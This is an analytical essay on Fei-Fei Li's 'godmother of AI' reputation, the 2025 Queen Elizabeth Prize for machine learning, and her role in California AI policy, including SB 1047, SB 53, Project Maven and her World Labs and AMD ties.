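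Some coverage of Li credits her alone with ImageNet. Fortune's 2024 profile says she earned the nickname "godmother of AI" by "inventing" ImageNet, and the Queen Elizabeth Prize's biography, *Dr Fei-Fei Li*, calls her "the inventor of ImageNet and the ImageNet Challenge". Both leave out Jia Deng, Kai Li and the paid workers who checked the pictures. Li herself was more careful at the November 2025 panel, where she said that "my student and I" had realised data was the missing piece.

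Wadhwa also argues that refining and scaling an idea matters more than having it first. Li does rather well by that standard, since ImageNet's main advance over earlier collections was its scale.

The writer Paris Marx objects instead that such titles lend people authority on subjects outside their expertise. In an article for the Toronto Star, republished in the newsletter Disconnect, Marx accepts that Hinton made important contributions to AI but denies that this makes him the person to ask about its effects on society. Marx also calls human-level AI science fiction and says chatbots only appear intelligent. That part of the article has aged badly, but the point about authority doesn't depend on it and applies to Li's reassurances about AI as much as to Hinton's warnings.

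"Godmother of AI" is also a broad title for someone whose main contribution was to computer vision. Language models mostly learn by predicting the next word in ordinary text, which nobody has to label. ImageNet helped them only indirectly, through the wider turn to neural networks.

### What the prize recognises

The Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering goes to engineers "responsible for groundbreaking innovations that have been of global benefit to humanity", as quoted in Princeton University's *Nobel laureate John Hopfield and alumna Fei-Fei Li honored by King Charles* (2025). Past winners include Tim Berners-Lee, who created the World Wide Web. Lord Vallance, who chairs the foundation that runs the prize, announced the 2025 winners on February 4 at the Science Museum in London. King Charles presented the awards at St James's Palace on November 5. Li was the only woman among the seven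 winners, who shared the prize. The prize money was £500,000, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering.

The 2025 prize was for "Modern Machine Learning". On its website, QEPrize, the foundation says that recent advances needed algorithms, processing power and benchmark datasets, and it divides the credit among the three. GZERO Media lists the winners' institutions at the time.

| Laureates | Institutions | Contribution |
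|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, John Hopfield, Yann LeCun | Mila; Vector Institute; Princeton; New York University and Meta | The conceptual foundations of neural networks |
| Jensen Huang, Bill Dally | Nvidia | Graphics chips and the designs that let machine learning grow |
| Fei-Fei Li | Stanford | High-quality datasets for training programs and measuring progress |

All seven winners except Hopfield described some of this work at the Financial Times's Future of AI summit on November 6, the day after the ceremony. Hinton said that in about 1984 he had trained a tiny language model to predict the next word, and that getting from there to today's models took forty years because researchers lacked the computing power and data.

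Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, recalled a breakfast in 2010 with Andrew Ng, who was then using 16,000 ordinary processors at Google to find cats in internet pictures. Dally and a colleague repeated the experiment on 48 graphics chips, and the result convinced him that Nvidia should design its chips for neural networks. Li said she had tried one object-recognition algorithm after another, including neural networks, before deciding that the machines were "starved with data".

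The prize recognises Li for her work on data and benchmarks, with ImageNet as the example. Stanford HAI's *Fei-Fei Li Wins Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering* (2025) says the award also recognised her "for championing human-centered AI and industry innovation", but the citation mentions neither. The prize's biography of Li praises her advocacy for diversity in AI, but as background rather than as a reason for the award.

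LeCun told the panel that ImageNet's success also had a drawback. In the 2000s he, Hinton and Bengio had pursued self-supervised learning, in which a program finds structure in data without labels. ImageNet then made supervised learning, which needs labelled examples, work far better than they had expected, and most of the field switched to it. LeCun said it took until about 2016 or 2017 to persuade people that they needed self-supervised learning, which is how language models now learn. The transcript attributes some of these words to the moderator, but they are clearly LeCun's. His complaint is also strong evidence of Li's influence, because ImageNet could have diverted the field only if many researchers used it.

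### The laureates' disagreement about risk

The winners disagree sharply about how dangerous AI is. Bengio told the panel that after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, he began to ask what would happen if people built machines smarter than themselves with goals nobody controlled, so he changed his whole research programme. Hinton, who has called AI a possible "extinction-level threat", said that machines able to win any debate with a human would probably arrive within twenty years.

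Huang, who runs Nvidia, was unworried. Asked when machines would match human intelligence, he said they already had enough general intelligence to be very useful, and that the timing was "a bit of an academic question". Nvidia sells the chips that most of these systems run on, so he has an obvious interest in moving straight to applications. According to the BBC, LeCun has written that apocalyptic warnings are overblown. He told the panel that language models alone would not reach human-level intelligence and that no robot was yet as smart as a cat.

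The transcript's speaker labels are unreliable in the last round of answers. A prediction that AI might do an employee's job within about five years and speed up its own development by doing AI research is attributed to LeCun, but it sounds much more like Bengio. An answer under Bengio's name about needing a new paradigm sounds like LeCun.

Li placed herself between the two camps. "Both extreme rhetorics concern me," she told the BBC on the day of the ceremony, and she asked for a more "pragmatic" discussion based on science. At the panel she called AI a "civilizational technology" and said human values should stay at its centre. Another answer has no speaker's name but is almost certainly hers, since the speaker refers to recognising 22,000 kinds of object, the number of categories in ImageNet. The speaker compares AI to aeroplanes, which fly differently from birds, and predicts that human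 intelligence will always have a critical place in society.

Her earlier remarks mostly support this description. In her Fortune appearance, she dismissed some of the grander commercial claims for AI as hype. She also called the "doom and gloom" about generative AI overblown, according to Quartz. But on the question that divides Hinton from LeCun, she is closer to LeCun. MIT Technology Review's *AI is at an inflection point, Fei-Fei Li says* (2023) reports that she respected Hinton's worry about human extinction but thought other risks were more urgent.

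The prize can't settle who is right about AI risk, because Hinton and LeCun both won it and they disagree. Its criterion of "global benefit to humanity" implies that machine learning has done good so far, but Hinton and Bengio accepted the award on those terms and still fear what comes next. The winners' views deserve some weight on technical questions close to their own work, such as Li's view of what a benchmark can measure. But the question of whether governments should restrict the most capable models is far removed from labelling pictures, designing chips or the early neural network research that made Hinton famous.

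Before the award ceremony, the winners met Liz Kendall, Britain's technology secretary, at 10 Downing Street. According to UKTN (2025), they discussed engineering advances in machine learning and in wind energy, the subject of the 2024 prize.

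## How Li's standing is used in AI policy

Li was advising governments before the press called her the "godmother of AI". She testified at a congressional hearing on AI in 2018, and in August 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed her as one of seven outside scientists on his Scientific Advisory Board. The first firmly dated use of the label came that October, and the Queen Elizabeth Prize followed in 2025, so her research and her posts at Google and Stanford better explain the testimony and the appointment than the label or the prize does. The label later became useful to people who wanted to cite her in political arguments, most clearly in the fight over California's SB 1047.

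### Li's case against SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 to reduce the risk that a frontier model would cause a disaster. According to Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, the bill covered only models that took 10^26 computing operations and at least $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to test them, publish safety plans, undergo a yearly outside audit and be able to shut down any copy under their control. Garrison Lovely writes in Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) that a developer whose safeguards fell short of industry best practice or government standards could have owed damages if its model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

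Li (2024) criticized the bill in Fortune on August 6. The headline began *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill* and did not give her name. The photo caption also used the label. Editors usually write headlines, so Li may not have chosen the wording.

Li argued that SB 1047 would punish the original developer when someone else misused a model. She wrote that nobody, least of all "budding coders and entrepreneurs", can predict every use of a model, so developers would become defensive. This overstates the bill's reach. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which budding coders don't build, and a developer with proper safeguards would not have been liable just because it failed to foresee a misuse. Brookings points out that existing law already required AI developers to take reasonable care, so the bill mostly spelled out what that meant.

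She also objected to the shutdown rule, which she called a "kill switch". She argued that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that its developer could delete at any time, and that this would "devastate the open-source community", which shares models that anyone can download and change. Wiener said that the rule covered only models in the developer's possession. Yoshua Bengio (2024), who replied to Li in Fortune nine days later, said this exception was there specifically so that open-source developers could comply. Li seems to have been wrong about this, because once someone has downloaded a model, its developer no longer controls that copy and would have had no duty to shut it down.

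House Science Committee Democrats made a better argument for her conclusion. They told Wiener that companies would stop releasing open models if they might be liable for what other people did with them. Bengio partly conceded the point, writing that compliance would not be trivial for open models much more advanced than those of 2024. He thought the burden was justified because nobody can take back a model after its release. His example was an open model that people were already using to produce child pornography on a massive scale.

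Li feared for academic research in particular, because students learn by studying open models and universities have much less data and computing power than companies. She acknowledged that academic models fell below the bill's threshold, but she wanted enough public investment for them to exceed it. Universities would then be training models as large as those of the leading companies, and it's hard to see why the same precautions shouldn't apply.

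Finally, Li complained that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes. It did, but California passed separate laws on deepfakes the same summer. She said she was not against regulating AI and offered to work with Wiener on a better bill. Bengio wrote that he, like Li, would prefer federal rules, but he thought Congress was too gridlocked to pass any.

### How opponents of the bill used her name

The day after Li's article appeared, CalChamber, the state's main business lobby, published a summary titled *'Godmother of AI' Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*. On August 15, eight Democratic members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom, asking him to veto the bill. According to Roll Call, they complained that it focused on "hypothetical existential risks" and neglected demonstrable ones such as misinformation. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also issued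 a statement opposing the bill. According to Lovely, both the letter and Pelosi's statement cited Li, whom Pelosi called "one of the top AI thinkers globally". Fortune (2024) then reported that Pelosi and her colleagues had sided with the "Godmother of AI".

Pelosi appealed to Li's academic reputation, while the lobbyists and journalists used the "godmother of AI" label. The label made good headlines, but it is much less clear that it changed any votes. The legislature still passed the bill, with an average of about two-thirds of members in favour across the two chambers.

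Li was one of many opponents of SB 1047. Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed the bill, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led a campaign against it. Bloomberg Law reports that the AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, made a similar argument about open models.

### The veto and the California working group

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (California Governor's Office, 2024), he objected that the bill applied strict rules to large models whether or not they were used in high-risk settings. This resembles Li's complaint about an arbitrary threshold, but he didn't repeat her warnings about open models or universities. Engadget quotes his veto message, in which he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting but wanted rules based on an "empirical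 trajectory analysis" of AI systems.

The same announcement named three experts who would help the state design better safeguards. It twice introduced Li as the "godmother of AI", but introduced Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as a member of a National Academy of Sciences committee on computing and ethics, and Jennifer Tour Chayes as a dean at Berkeley. Li's post at Stanford HAI appeared only in the signature under her statement. ABC News reported that Li opposed the bill Newsom was vetoing, but the announcement did not mention her opposition.

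The "godmother of AI" label helped Newsom present his veto of the safety bill as something other than a victory for the industry. Without the label, readers would have seen a governor reject the bill and then seek advice from one of its opponents. The label was not the only reason for Li's advisory role, since Stanford had been working with the state under an executive order that Newsom issued in September 2023.

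The group published its final report on June 17, 2025. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) took no position on any particular bill. It proposed a policy of "trust but verify", in which companies publish more about their safety practices and outsiders can check what they publish. Li was one of three co-leads, and 23 people share authorship, so some sentences may not reflect her opinion. Bengio, who had argued against her the year before, was among the draft's reviewers.

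The report gives more weight to unobserved risks than Li's Fortune article did. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that good policy should draw on "not only observed harms but also prediction and analysis", including simulations, historical cases and tests in which people try to make a model misbehave. Their reasons were that the science of testing AI is immature, so requiring the kind of trials used in medicine would leave policymakers with very little evidence, and that early decisions about a technology are hard to reverse, as the history of the internet shows. They warned that powerful AI without safeguards could cause severe and possibly irreversible harm, but noted that experts disagree about how likely this is.

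### What entered SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, exactly one year after the veto. The California Governor's Office (2025) says the law builds on the working group's recommendations. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *California governor signs sweeping AI law* (2025) reports that the law's main provisions require the most advanced AI companies to report their safety protocols and the greatest risks from their technology, and strengthen protection for employees who warn the public.

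| Measure | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Working group | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety protocols | Required | Supported | Required |
| Whistleblower protection | Required | Supported | Required |
| Reports of serious incidents | Required | Supported | Required |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit | Supported, with legal protection for evaluators | Not required |
| Ability to shut down a model | Required | Not among its principles | Not required |
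| Liability for disasters | Yes | Not among its principles | No |

SB 53 leaves out shutdown and liability, the two measures that Li attacked most strongly, but it still uses computing power to decide which models it covers. Li had called that kind of threshold arbitrary, but the report she co-led describes thresholds as "often imperfect but necessary".

The working group probably deserves less credit for the content of SB 53 than the governor's office gives it, because Wiener had already put safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblower protection into SB 1047. The group's main contribution may have been political, since its report gave Wiener and Newsom a shared starting point after a bitter public disagreement.

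### "Science, not science fiction"

In February 2025, ahead of the AI Action Summit in Paris, Li proposed three principles for AI policy. The best known was that policy should rest on "science, not science fiction", by which she meant that governments should be more scientific in judging what AI can and can't do. The Queen Elizabeth Prize probably didn't bring her to the debate, because she was already co-leading the California group and the winners had been announced only days before she proposed the principles.

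Li had taken the same position at the UN Security Council in December 2024. According to Stanford HAI's profile of her, she stressed evidence-based policy, public-sector leadership and international cooperation there.

The dispute is over what counts as science, since hardly anyone would defend policy based on science fiction. If the slogan means that governments should act only on harms they have already seen, it is open to the objection that supporters of SB 1047 raised after the veto. In a California State Senate press release, they warned that catastrophic threats from AI "may materialize quickly" and called the delay a gamble with public safety. A government that waits for proof of harm may act too late to prevent a disaster.

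The slogan could also mean that forecasts should be careful and testable. That would fit the California report, which recommends simulations and adversarial tests for this purpose, much as engineers calculate whether a bridge will stand before anyone drives over it. But "science fiction" is a poor phrase for this weaker claim, because it suggests that extreme risks are imaginary. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the prize with Li, take those risks seriously on scientific grounds.

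### Public money for research

In AI policy, Li has argued most consistently for research funding. In her SB 1047 article she said she had urged President Biden to adopt a "moonshot mentality" towards AI education and research. In May 2025 she warned in Semafor that the United States would lose ground if it cut research funding and student visas. That December she and other Stanford scholars asked the federal government to support "team science", in which large academic groups would use AI to make discoveries together.

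Li gave the fullest version of the argument to Nuwer (2026), in Scientific American's *Fei-Fei Li*. She said that American science is still the healthiest in the world, but that federal investment has not grown for many years. AI research needs expensive computing power, data and skilled people, and she said all three are moving into private companies. She welcomed companies' innovation but called the trend unsustainable, because basic research trains the next generation and leads to discoveries that no company has yet thought to fund. She also wanted more money for science teaching in schools, partly because immigration limits mean the country will need more scientists of its own.

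Her career supports the argument, since ImageNet began as an unfashionable university project and companies later built on it. But one success does not show how much a government should spend, and Li did not give Scientific American a figure. Stanford would also clearly benefit from the funding.

Her statements about who should govern AI are less specific. In August 2026, she told the podcaster Andrew Huberman that society as a whole, not just the technology industry, should shape AI's future.

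### Project Maven and AI in war

In 2018, while Li was at Google Cloud, Google employees protested against Project Maven, the company's Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage. The New York Times obtained internal emails in which Li supported the contract but worried about how it would look. "Avoid at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI," she wrote, because weaponized AI was perhaps the most sensitive topic in the field. She told the newspaper it was "deeply against my principles" to work on any project she thought would weaponize AI. Google decided not to renew the contract.

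The emails and the statement are consistent only if Li did not regard Maven as weaponizing AI. Google told its staff that the work was for "non-offensive purposes", and software that finds vehicles in a video does not itself fire weapons. The protesters worried that the military could use the results to choose whom to attack. The quoted emails are about publicity and don't address that worry.

Li returned to the subject in a podcast interview with the writer Walter Isaacson, released on December 1, 2026. Gioino (2026), in *'Godmother of AI' once said weaponizing AI went against her principles*, reports her saying it was "hardly pragmatic and realistic" to imagine that armies would not use AI. She said people have fought with every tool they had, from stones to aeroplanes. Isaacson asked which was more dangerous, military use of AI or technology companies refusing to help with national security.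 Li declined to choose, calling the subject "thorny" and saying she didn't think it had a single answer.

Gioino's description of the remarks as a shift is only partly right. In 2018 Li described what she herself would refuse to work on, and in 2026 she mostly predicted what armies would do. A person can hold both views. The clearer change is in what she was willing to defend. "Sometimes we need that to defend peace," she told Isaacson, adding that people sometimes need to control AI so that it does not hurt anyone unnecessarily. She did not tell him how to separate necessary from unnecessary harm, which companies have to do when deciding whether to accept military work.

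Gioino also writes that few people have "more standing" than Li to comment on AI in war, citing her immigrant childhood, her physics degree and ImageNet. None of these makes someone an expert on weapons. Her time at Google during the Maven dispute is better evidence because she faced the problem there, but it doesn't show that she solved it.

### World Labs, AMD and Li's independence

Critics of Li's Fortune article on SB 1047 object that it did not mention World Labs, the company she was running, or Andreessen Horowitz's investment in it. An opinion piece in The Guardian accused her of repeating the firm's "misleading talking points" without disclosing the connection. Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 1047, reposted the piece on its website, so the accusation comes from one side of the dispute, but readers can easily confirm the omission in the Fortune article.

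World Labs did not formally launch until September 2024, when it announced $230 million in funding, and Fortune (2024) mentioned the company in its report on the veto. By then Li was on partial leave from Stanford to work on business ventures. Newsom's announcement identified her only by the "godmother of AI" label and her Stanford post, and the working group's report lists her under Stanford University.

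The bill would probably not have covered World Labs at the time, since a $100 million model would have used nearly half of its money. Many academics without such investors shared Li's concern for universities and open models. These facts don't show why she opposed the bill, but readers and legislators should still have known about the investment, because they were relying on her as an independent scientist. Fortune did better with Bengio's reply, which ended with a note that Wiener's office had helped arrange it.

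A similar question arose in July 2026, when Li and eight colleagues published a Stanford HAI brief on governing world models, AI systems that represent three-dimensional space. World Labs was building such systems.

AMD's purchase of World Labs gives her a larger interest. *AMD acquires Fei-Fei Li's physical AI startup World Labs for $8.2 billion* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that AMD agreed to pay entirely in its own stock. As a co-founder, Li presumably received some of those shares. If so, her wealth now depends partly on AMD's success. The sale closed on November 16, 2026, and Evertiq reports that she answers directly to Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive. The companies were close before the sale. Li publicly described Su as a great friend and an early investor in World Labs, and AMD's *Investing in World Labs* says that AMD first invested in the company's Series B, an early funding round. Nvidia,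 AMD's main rival, had also invested.

AMD has a direct stake in several subjects that governments might ask Li about. US export rules limit which AI chips it can sell to China, and Congress is debating whether to tighten them. Public money for university computing would buy chips that AMD might supply, and military use of AI also creates demand for chips. Li held her views on research funding and open models long before she joined AMD, so they didn't come from the job. But Su described the purchase as a way to "strengthen the open AI ecosystem", so when Li argues for open models now, she is also supporting her employer's business strategy.
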